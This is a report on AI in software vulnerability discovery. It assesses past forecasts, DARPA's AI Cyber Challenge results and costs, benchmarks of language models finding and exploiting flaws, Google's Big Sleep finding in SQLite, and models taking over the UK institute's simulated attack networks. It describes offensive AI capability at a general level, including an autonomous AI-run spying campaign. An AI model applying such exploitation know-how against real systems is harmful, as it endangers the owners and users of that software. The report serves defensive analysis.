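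The diagnosis behind CHESS has held up better. Shapira describes a 2026 test of language model agents on 30 new web tasks. The planning agent identified the right flaw in 23 tasks, and the system exploited 19 of those. The planning agent never recognised the flaw in the other seven, and the system repeatedly struggled with flaws in business rules.

### What came out of the 2016 machines

ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a commercial product for software developers. An advertisement in Vamosi's podcast offers to add "advanced fuzz testing" to a customer's development process, a much narrower service than attacking and repairing software automatically. It is also easier to sell, because a company with its own programmers can use an input that crashes its software without trusting a machine to rewrite the program, and it has no use for automatic attacks on rivals.

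Shellphish, which had published the code of its 2016 machine, returned in 2025 for DARPA's next contest with a new system called ARTIPHISHELL. A start-up is to turn ARTIPHISHELL into a commercial product, according to the ACTION AI Institute, a research centre whose director advises the team.

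## Policy forecasts about AI and hacking, 2016 to 2022

ForAllSecure sold its product to companies that write software. Most organisations only run software that someone else wrote, so they have less use for a machine that finds and repairs flaws. *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks*, a commentary on the 2016 contest from Brookings, a Washington research institute, explains that when a machine finds a flaw, the customer usually can't change the code and has to wait for the vendor's patch. Managers may then allow changes only once a week or month. Some networks even forbid ordinary scans, for fear of crashing an important old server.

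By this reasoning, automation helps attackers more than defenders, whose problems are "seldom technological". Verizon's figures show the same delay nine years later. Between 2018 and 2021, policy researchers made broader forecasts about AI and hacking, some of which did not account for this delay.

### Cheaper labour for attackers

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, AI companies and advocacy groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report based partly on a workshop in Oxford. They argued that attackers normally have to choose between hitting many targets and hitting them effectively, because a tailored attack takes skilled labour. If software can do that labour, more people can carry out tailored attacks, and people already able to do so can carry out more of them.

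Automation also makes less valuable targets worth attacking. For example, a tailored attack that brings in $1,000 on average would lose money if it took $5,000 worth of an expert's time, but it would be profitable if software cut the cost to $50.

Brundage and colleagues applied this argument to finding vulnerabilities as well as to fraud, drones and propaganda. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023. They expected attackers' ability to do harm with digital and robotic systems to increase significantly in that time if researchers kept publishing their work openly. They declined to say who would benefit in the long run, writing that any confident prediction was impossible.

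The reasoning has held up well. In Heelan's experiment of January 2026, a full attempt at writing an exploit with a language model cost about $30, for work that would otherwise need a specialist. The timing was less accurate, except for fraud. In 2018 the researchers knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they thought one was likely soon. In late 2019 a criminal used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer $243,000, according to *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020).

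The forecast was right about breaking into computers, but it came true late. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from an AI policy institute, analyses a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The campaign appears to be the first publicly known case of AI systems carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. Anthropic's report came almost three years after the forecast's five-year period ended, though attackers may have done the same earlier without anyone noticing.

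Brundage and colleagues' forecast for security outcomes is too vague to score. They expected more attacks, on a larger scale and of more kinds, "absent preparation", so if attacks had not increased, they could have credited the preparation.

The argument about labour costs may have aged well because it concerned a fall in the price of an existing kind of attack, which is a change in quantity. Such changes may follow more regular patterns than the effects of new kinds of weapon. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, points out that new kinds of weapon call for new tactics, which people discover partly by trial and error, so nobody can foresee all the weapons' effects.

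### Faster defenders and cleaner code

A month later, the security writer Bruce Schneier reached a more hopeful conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2018) argued that defence was weaker than attack because it depended more on people. Computers can launch attacks in milliseconds, but people have to tell real attacks from false alarms and decide how to respond. If AI did this work at computer speed, it could "tip the scales more toward defense".

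Schneier gave no date and expected many of his details to be wrong, so the forecast is too vague to score. When he posted the essay online, a reader named David Rudling objected that attackers would gain the advantage unless software developers paid for more AI testing than was normal at the time.

Schneier was right that people are the slow part of defence, but his conclusion doesn't follow from this, because much of the delay comes from permission and caution rather than slow thinking. Even if an AI system recognises a dangerous flaw in a second, the fix has to wait if the vendor has no patch or the next maintenance window is three weeks away.

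Three years later, Schneier (2021) gave a different reason for optimism in *The Coming AI Hackers*, which is mostly about how AI might find loopholes in tax codes and other systems of rules. A developer can examine a program before releasing it, so a company with an AI tool could remove every flaw the tool can find before attackers see the product. Microsoft had used SAGE in this way on Windows 7. Schneier concluded that over the long run a technology for finding software vulnerabilities "favors the defense", and he could imagine a time when they no longer existed.

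This argument works only if the developer's tool is at least as good as the attacker's and remains so after release. A program in which a 2026 tool finds no flaws may still have many that a 2028 tool can find. Böhme and Falk's critics had made a similar point about fuzzers. When a later tool finds a flaw, the developer has to issue a patch and users have to install it. The long-run forecast has no date, so nobody can show that it is wrong.

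Schneier also guessed that AI systems would routinely beat human teams at capture the flag in less than a decade, which means by April 2031. It is too early to judge, but Veria Labs' win at BSidesSF in 2026 suggests that he may be right, at least about ordinary contests. One of his reasons was that human teams would stay much the same while machines improved, but many of the best teams have since started using AI, which makes them harder for a machine to beat.

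He added that entirely autonomous attacks were still years away. The campaign Anthropic reported came four and a half years later, so he was right.

### Why attackers might not bother

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published two reports subtitled "Hype and Reality". In the first, Buchanan and colleagues examined the steps of an attack, from choosing a target to doing the damage, to see where machine learning would help. They concluded that machine learning was overhyped but still important.

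Their main argument was that attackers would adopt machine learning only if it was simpler, cheaper or more effective than what they already had. NotPetya, the malware that Russia released in 2017, caused billions of dollars in damage using a known vulnerability and a common password-stealing tool. Attackers who wanted to cause that kind of damage had little reason to develop anything more complicated.

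They also described practical obstacles. To train a system that hides in a company's network traffic, an attacker needs recordings of that traffic. The attacker usually has to break in to get them, and by then may not need the system. People who understood both machine learning and hacking were also very rare.

Buchanan and colleagues therefore forecast that machine learning would not fundamentally change the steps of an attack in the "near- to mid-term", but they didn't say when the mid-term would end. If they meant five years, they were right. Anthropic reported the spying campaign exactly five years after they published, and one campaign does not prove a fundamental change.

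Buchanan and colleagues' main argument is a good explanation of why so little happened at first, but the obstacles it described later weakened. The developer of a general language model has already paid to train it, and the model takes instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can use it without collecting data from the victim or knowing how to train a model. They had allowed for this, writing that their conclusion might change if the techniques became more accessible.

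They were less cautious about human skill, writing that there would "always be a significant role for humans in finding and exploiting software weaknesses". People still do much of this work, so the statement isn't wrong yet. But "always" is hard to defend, because the models in Heelan's experiment wrote their exploits without human help.

The second CSET report, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021), covered defence and distinguished two ways of judging whether a technology is transformative. One compares the present with an imagined present without the technology. By that standard, machine learning had already transformed security, because spam filtering at today's scale would be almost impossible without it. The other compares the present with the past. By that standard, a technology had to either lastingly reduce the number of threats that people must deal with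 or meaningfully change how defenders work.

Musser and Garriott expected gains to be "incremental rather than transformative", barring major breakthroughs. By the stricter standard, this forecast is too vague to score, because the exception for breakthroughs covers what happened next. They also called their conclusions "preliminary, not predictive", but a government that relied on their report in 2021 would probably have prepared for slow change and been surprised within five years.

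The first part of their test is still useful. If the number of flaws slowed patching in 2025, as Verizon believes, better tools for finding flaws had not yet reduced the work people had to do, and may have increased it. A technology's capabilities can therefore change very quickly while it helps defenders only incrementally or makes their work harder.

Both CSET reports also rejected the idea that AI would favour one side overall. Buchanan and colleagues thought it "far too broad" to ask whether machine learning would help attackers or defenders, because the advantage would go to whoever had the money and skill to use each tool well. Musser and Garriott expected text generation to favour attackers, who could write better fraudulent emails, and attack detection to favour defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) took this approach much further by listing forty-four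 expected effects. Such a list is probably more accurate than a single verdict, but it is also harder to prove wrong, since some of the effects will almost certainly occur.

### The bet on specialised tools

The CSET researchers expected much of the progress in finding vulnerabilities to come from tools built for security. Musser and Garriott rated four preventive tasks by their importance and by how much new forms of machine learning might transform them:

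| Task | Expected technology | Importance | Potential for transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Deep learning | High | Medium-high |
| Penetration testing | Reinforcement learning | High | Medium-high |
| Sorting bug reports | Language processing and older methods | Medium | Medium |
| Judging how serious a flaw is | Language processing and older methods | Medium | Medium-low |

In penetration testing, an organisation pays experts to attack its network and report the weaknesses. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it for success.

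The forecasters chose the right tasks but expected the wrong kind of tool to transform them. Their evidence for deep learning included NeuFuzz, a fuzzer that found three times as many crash-causing inputs as a modified version of a leading rival. This count is weak evidence because one bug can cause thousands of crashes. A more important advance came when language models started writing harnesses, which required little change to the fuzzers themselves.

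In the penetration testing research, programs trained on simulated networks of around ten machines, and the computation required rose steeply with each added machine or possible action. By late 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model had beaten the British government's hardest simulated network.

Buchanan and colleagues at CSET were partly right about reinforcement learning, which they had called the most promising method over the medium to long term. Developers now use it to train language models, for example by rewarding a model when its code passes a test. But it has contributed to hacking mainly by improving general-purpose models, whereas the CSET researchers had imagined an agent trained to attack networks.

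Musser and Garriott listed language models among four recent breakthroughs, but for preventive work they saw language processing as useful mainly for reading bug reports and descriptions of flaws. Buchanan and colleagues expected attackers to use GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, to write fraudulent emails in a trusted person's style. In 2021, Schneier described language models as a kind of "sophisticated statistical parroting". He expected AI to become good at finding vulnerabilities, but only after researchers had solved many problems specific to that field.

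His 2018 essay had been closer to what happened. He imagined AI systems doing whatever human security experts do, only faster and on a larger scale, without tying this to any particular tool. Brundage and colleagues were also partly right. They noted that the methods behind recent advances were often general-purpose, and wrote that they would not be surprised if AI soon became competent at many more security tasks. However, their example of automated vulnerability discovery was a fuzzer guided by a neural network.

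Buchanan and colleagues at CSET had evidence that experts underestimate general progress in AI. Some experts had thought a computer victory over the best Go players was ten years away, and it came in less than two. Observers then predicted that the video game StarCraft II would take five years, and a program reached grandmaster level in 18 months. Buchanan and colleagues concluded that nobody should rule out a usable reinforcement learning system for attackers within a few years, but they did not apply the same lesson to language models.

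### Who foresaw the costly transition

A forecast that defenders will win in the long run can mislead if it leaves out what happens before then. Walker and Brumley hoped the Cyber Grand Challenge's technology would let defenders fix flaws first, and they made this mistake more clearly than the policy researchers did.

Among the policy texts, only Schneier's two essays leaned towards the view that defenders would benefit more. In the 2018 essay he did not mention a transition, but in 2021 he wrote that "the transition period will be dangerous", because attackers would use the new tools on code already in use, which in many cases nobody could patch. Garfinkel and Dafoe had also distinguished the short run from the long run in 2019.

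Brundage and colleagues had described such a transition in detail in 2018, in a fictional scenario about malware called WannaLaugh. Neural networks improve fuzzing, and at first large companies and parts of Western governments use it to secure their systems. After a year or two, criminals adopt the same methods and keep adding new exploits to their malware. Fully patched computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not. The malware infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. Software makers stop the epidemic by having computers attack and clean infected machines, which permanently disables millions more.

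Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so this report does not judge whether the story came true. They still showed that they understood the problem by describing how large organisations with the most to lose would protect themselves first, while small companies, poorer states and individuals would depend on defences that were cheap or built into ordinary products. They thought protecting these groups might require regulation, because the people harmed by an insecure device often cannot fix it.

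## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2026: language models join the older tools

DARPA announced a second contest for cyber reasoning systems in August 2023, two years after Musser and Garriott forecast incremental gains from machine learning. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge could use commercial language models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits to help pay for them. DARPA later recalled that competitors were sceptical at first and expected traditional program analysis to win.

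### What DARPA changed

Each system in the AI Cyber Challenge worked alone and received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, whereas the machines of 2016 had attacked one another's copies of small programs on an artificial operating system. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored tasks in the final, drawn from 24 projects that ranged from libexif, a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, a network tool with 4.9 million. All the projects used the OSS-Fuzz format, so the scored tasks came with build instructions and fuzzing harnesses.

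The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on known flaws, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. In two-thirds of the tasks, the systems received a change to the code and had six hours to find any flaw the change introduced. In the others, they had 12 hours to search a whole project. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

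| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on a warning from a static analysis tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle, which links submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A patch earned three times as many points as a proof because it saves a developer more work. In the 2016 final, by contrast, most teams lost points by patching. Proofs, patches and verdicts earned fewer points the later they were submitted, losing up to half their value by the deadline.

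Wrong submissions reduced a system's total for the task, but only slightly unless they made up a large share of its submissions. The published reductions fit a formula in which the system kept 1 − (1 − r)^4 of its score, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 50 percent of the time lost 6 percent, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent.

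Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Each could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, starting in late June 2025, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August.

### One flaw in Atlantis

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe how it worked. Suppose a change to a C library creates a flaw like Heartbleed in the code that reads files. Atlantis would handle the flaw like this:

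1. A manager program receives the code and the change. It decides how much of the remaining budget to spend and rents roughly 3,000 processor cores.
2. It compiles the library in several versions, including one with sanitizers.
3. Several fuzzers run side by side and share inputs that reach new code. Language models read the harness and the changed lines, then write short programs that generate files in the right format for the fuzzers to use.
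4. One file sets off a sanitizer. The manager repeats the crash, confirms that the file doesn't crash the version from before the change, and compares the crash with earlier ones in case it is a duplicate. It then submits the file as a proof of vulnerability.
5. Language model agents search the code and write possible patches. Atlantis had eight such agents with different designs, and it stopped when one of them produced a patch that compiled, withstood the proof and passed the project's own tests.
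6. The manager submits the patch and bundles it with the proof.

The rules allowed patches without a proof, but Atlantis never submitted one, because its makers wanted to be sure that each patch fixed something.

One module, which used language models in many ways to generate inputs, supplied 84 of the 118 proofs that passed the organisers' automatic check, though the logs are incomplete. The concolic engine, a descendant of DART, contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

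### Two other designs

The security company Theori, some of whose team had worked on Mayhem, built RoboDuck, which relied on language models at every stage and kept fuzzing as a backup. The models read the code one function at a time or in large chunks and listed suspected flaws (Theori, 2025). A conventional static analyser added more, but about 99.9 percent of its warnings were false.

To filter these reports, RoboDuck first had a model estimate how likely each one was to be real, at about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent then investigated the fifth rated most likely to be real, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, this costs about $1,010, compared with $5,000 to investigate them all. Other agents tried to write an input that triggered each surviving flaw, while the patching agents worked on a fix at the same time.

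Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, had a more mixed design. The team built it on the principle that conventional analysis works very well for certain problems, according to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. Fuzzers found the crashes, using some inputs from language models. Four agents then worked in sequence to find the cause, plan a repair, write it and learn from failed attempts. The team avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones would work if it divided the task into small enough steps.

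Buttercup nevertheless spent $21,100 on language models, almost twice RoboDuck's $11,500, so spending was a poor measure of how much a team's design depended on the models.

RoboDuck submitted 34 correct proofs and about 20 correct patches, and Buttercup submitted 28 and 19. But RoboDuck submitted 63 patches in total, compared with Buttercup's 24. Most of RoboDuck's incorrect patches came in bursts on a few tasks. They kept Theori, RoboDuck's developer, out of second place, which it missed by 8.7 points after losing 16.3 for inaccuracy. The ranking doesn't show which design was better, because both systems also broke down partway through.

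### Counting the results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Its percentages differ from those DARPA programme manager Andrew Carney showed on stage in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, stage slides | Final, corrected release |
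|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

DARPA says in an editor's note that the contest's administrator reviewed the total and reduced it from 70 to 63, but it doesn't give a reason. The seven missing flaws were probably in five tasks that the organisers had left out of the scoring because they lacked harnesses. The slides list 53 tasks from 28 projects, while Zhang and colleagues' 63 flaws belong to the 48 scored tasks from 24 projects.

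The teams patched 80 percent of the 54 flaws they found. The release gives this figure as 68 percent, but that is the share of all 63 flaws.

The improvement since the semifinal is large, but the two events differed in budget and rules. Nearly 40 systems competed in the semifinal on five projects, with only a few hundred dollars of computing. A system also had to prove a flaw itself before earning points for a patch, a rule the organisers dropped for the final. Better language models, larger budgets and a year of engineering all helped raise the figures, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

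The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA (2024) reported one in the semifinal, in the database engine SQLite. In the final, DARPA counted 18 such flaws, six in C code and 12 in Java. It also counted 11 patches for them, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws and 12 patches.

Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that independent engineers reproduced 27 issues from the final, though some did not matter for security. Apache POI, a library for office documents, warns users to expect errors when it reads a file, so such an error isn't a vulnerability there. The projects had already fixed some of the other issues, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one. The count of 27 is therefore a better measure of what the systems could detect than of how many dangerous flaws they removed.

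### Why Atlantis won by so much

Atlantis scored 392.8 points and Buttercup 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. Buttercup stopped making much progress after the third of the final's seven phases, and RoboDuck after the fourth. A likely cause was Wireshark, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled with all its harnesses.

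Other teams had different faults. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory early in the contest. The team 42-b3yond-6ug submitted 41 correct proofs, more than anyone except Team Atlanta, but a software bug blocked most of its patches. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, failed on every task from Apache POI without reporting an error. The logs are too sparse to prove what caused each breakdown, but the study's account is more credible because several members of Team Atlanta helped write it and had little reason to credit their victory to other teams' crashes.

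They also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find. In laboratory tests, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed, and 15 of those 22 were in recent changes to the code. Language models were especially helpful when an input needed a complicated format or had to pass several logical checks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably combining ordinary fuzzing with a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three.

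The early sceptics were therefore partly right about finding flaws. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug came second in correct proofs, though it relied mainly on traditional analysis and used language models only in supporting roles. The sceptics were wrong about repair, since every finalist used language models to write patches, and patches and bundles earned about two-thirds of all points.

Those patches were less reliable than automatic tests suggested. When Zhang and colleagues gave the proofs to Claude Code, a general programming agent, it produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts found that 20 of them were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. About 16 percent of Atlantis's patches and 21 percent of Buttercup's were also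 wrong. Diecks's *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* reports a similar error rate, 20 to 40 percent, from a manual review of 630 AI-written patches. A project that installed such patches without human review would leave some flaws in place and add new faults.

### What a flaw cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for reported flaws. The comparison is misleading because, according to Carney's slides, $152 is the cost of one successful submission (a proof, patch, verdict or bundle). If all seven teams succeeded with all four types of submission for the same flaw, that flaw would count as 28 successes and cost $4,256.

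The teams spent about $359,000 in total, so DARPA's average of $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, after removing each team's own duplicates, so DARPA's figure must include many duplicates. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

| What the $359,000 is divided by | Number | Cost of each |
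|---|---|---|
| Successful submissions, as DARPA counted them | About 2,360 | $152 |
| Submissions without a team's own duplicates | 590 | About $610 |
| Different planted flaws found | 54 | About $6,600 |
| Different planted flaws patched | 43 | About $8,300 |

The $6,600 figure is more comparable to a bounty, because a company normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. But it is too high for a customer who needs only one system. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 per correct proof, Trail of Bits $1,400 and Theori $940, and these sums also paid for patches. In an OpenSSF podcast, Carney spoke of "tens to hundreds of dollars" for each vulnerability or patch. That range is defensible for the cheapest systems but not for the contest as a whole.

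These figures cover only computing and language models. They leave out the cost of the engineers, whose work DARPA supported with $2 million for each finalist, and of the experts who checked the patches. A company with a finished system wouldn't have to pay most of the development costs again but would still need people to review the results.

### The promises and what followed

Most of the claims made at the launch can't be scored. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) described a contest that would use AI to protect the country's most important software, which is a purpose rather than a forecast. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Launches AI Cyber Challenge at Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) quoted Perri Adams of DARPA as saying that, "if successful", the contest would produce "the next generation of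 cybersecurity tools". She didn't define success, so her claim is too vague to score.

After the semifinal, Carney said AI systems had shown that they could both identify and patch vulnerabilities. He was right about capability, and the final provided much stronger evidence. David Wheeler of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which advised the organisers, was more careful. In *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, he hoped that such tools would eventually find and fix vulnerabilities in all software, but added that no research is guaranteed to produce useful results. He gave no date, so his hope can't be scored as a forecast.

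At the final, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that publishing the systems' code was "immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders". Trail of Bits (2025) called Buttercup "production-ready" and invited people to run it on a laptop. All seven teams published their code, as the rules required. But more than six months later, Chin and colleagues found all seven systems "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down.

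Chin and colleagues stood to benefit from this verdict because they were offering a solution, and it is too harsh on some teams. By their own account, Trail of Bits, Theori and the team behind FuzzingBrain had released versions that could run on one machine, and Shellphish had published instructions for running its system that way. Winchell was right about publication, but practical use came late for most defenders.

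Their solution, OSS-CRS, is a common framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers and lets them use each other's results. They moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules to it, which took between one and just over four working days per module. The modules found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious, running on a single machine with a limit of 24 hours and $50 of language model use per run. If each project needed only one run, the language models cost no more than $40 per bug. This is better evidence of affordability than DARPA's $152 because the bugs were real and all different, but it also leaves out the cost of labour.

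DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses, up to $200,000 per team, to use their systems on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this round ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. DARPA awarded $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, though this doesn't show how much it cost to find each one. The results support the claim that the systems could work outside a contest, at least when their makers operated them.

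Some teams continued their work after the contest. FuzzingBrain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and Woeste reports that the projects' developers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Nobody has measured how many users installed these fixes. Winchell forecast that the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge," but he named neither a date nor a measure, so his forecast is too vague to score against security outcomes.

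The contest's main purpose was to protect critical infrastructure, but infrastructure operators were slow to adopt the systems. Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" of them, according to its researcher Tyler Nighswander. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted to try the tools but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, in a project with the US health department, but it had to build an entirely new system for them. The devices' software usually comes without source code, as the programs in the 2016 contest did.

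## Language models as vulnerability finders, 2023 to 2026: when the doubts were overtaken

Research soon supported the competitors who doubted language models at the start of the AI Cyber Challenge. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight of the most capable models on 228 pieces of code. The models gave different answers to the same question, supported them with faulty reasoning, and did poorly on realistic code. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) reported only modest success for 16 models on 5,000 code samples.

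Even a modest score on such a test can overstate how well a tool would work on real programs. The second study used balanced samples, in which flawed and sound code are about equally common, but most code in a real program is sound. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of flawed functions and 20 percent of sound ones. On a balanced test, four out of five of its warnings would be correct. In a program where one function in a hundred has a flaw, only about one warning in 26 would be correct.

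### The same models with better tools

The memory-safety tests in Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) required a model to read a C++ program and prove it was vulnerable by supplying an input that crashed it or forced an otherwise impossible result. Full success scored 1.0 and partial success scored less. The best models averaged 0.05 on buffer overflows and 0.24 on more advanced memory corruption. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

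Glazunov and Brand (2024), who worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, thought the test was unrealistically hard because a model had to reply with the input alone, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything first. Their system, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. It allowed up to 16 steps per attempt, and a separate program checked whether the final input worked.

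These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. For memory corruption, both versions of the test used a sanitizer to detect errors.

| Test | One try, answer only | Best of 20, answer only | One try with tools | Best of 20 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

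Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement of up to twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1.00, but that compares one try without tools to the best of 20 with them. With one try each, the improvement on buffer overflows was even larger. On memory corruption, tools hardly helped on the first try, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with them. The gain there came from repeated attempts, because the model could try a different idea each time and the checking program identified any that worked.

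When models had no tools, extra attempts at the buffer overflow test mostly raised the chance of a lucky guess. An input earned half marks if its length fell within a certain four-byte range, and every success in those runs came this way.

Ullah and colleagues and Bhatt and colleagues were right about the models as they tested them, and neither group forecast that the models would stay weak. Ullah and colleagues put "(Yet?)" in their title and wrote that models needed further advances before they could serve as general security assistants. Anyone who concluded from these results that language models would matter little for years was wrong about capability. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 with no change to the model, so the low score was partly due to the test.

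Glazunov and Brand were cautious about their success because, as in a hacking contest, each test program was certain to contain a flaw. They thought the tools had to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work, but they did not estimate how long that would take.

### How an agent searches

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In early October 2024 its agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an exploitable flaw in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software.

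The team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that remained. Attackers often do this by hand, because fixing one flaw may leave similar ones in place. The agent read the change and identified a possible flaw in how SQLite handled the conditions in certain queries. It adapted an existing test and ran it, but the test needed an extension that was not installed. The agent then searched the code for a built-in substitute, chose a feature that generates series of numbers, and used it in a new query, which crashed the program.

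The cause was slightly different from the one the agent had suspected. SQLite numbers columns from zero upwards, but uses −1 for a row's own identifier. One function did not allow for this. It subtracted one and used the result, −2, as a position in a list. In a release build, this would have made it write outside the list's memory. The agent had been vague about the mistake before the crash, but explained it accurately afterwards. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

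Unlike the agent, a fuzzer does not work from a hypothesis. Google Project Zero ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours, starting from files that already contained the right keywords, and it did not find the flaw. Code coverage was a poor guide because an input could reach the faulty code without triggering the flaw. AFL is also badly suited to database queries, since most random changes make a query invalid. OSS-Fuzz missed the flaw because its harness left out the feature that contained it.

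Symbolic execution could in principle calculate the exact column number that triggers the crash, but it would first have to find a path through SQLite's query parser. The agent avoided that problem because it could already write valid queries, but it lacked a solver's precision. An agent can be wrong at any step, so it needs a reliable check at the end, such as a crash. A search that finds nothing does not show that the code is safe.

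Google Project Zero called the result highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective. It also called the work a promising path to "an asymmetric advantage for defenders", which is too vague to score.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Eighteen months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure important software. Anthropic would not release the model to the general public straight away. The project's partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

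A summary of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model found long-standing bugs in OpenBSD and FreeBSD, gained higher privileges on Linux, and wrote exploits for published vulnerabilities. The OpenBSD result is notable because Ozment and Schechter had chosen to study that system because its developers were unusually careful.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine those into a complete one, rather than by its ability to find flaws. Heelan had said that the automatic exploit-writing tools of the 2010s could not do this kind of staged work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks, also called the model a major advance in exploit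 development. A model can be much better at exploitation than its predecessors and still find few new flaws in a well-tested program, which matters for judging what happened at curl.

### From weak networks to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures a broader skill with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over. Its first, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

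| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
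| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, nobody defended them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

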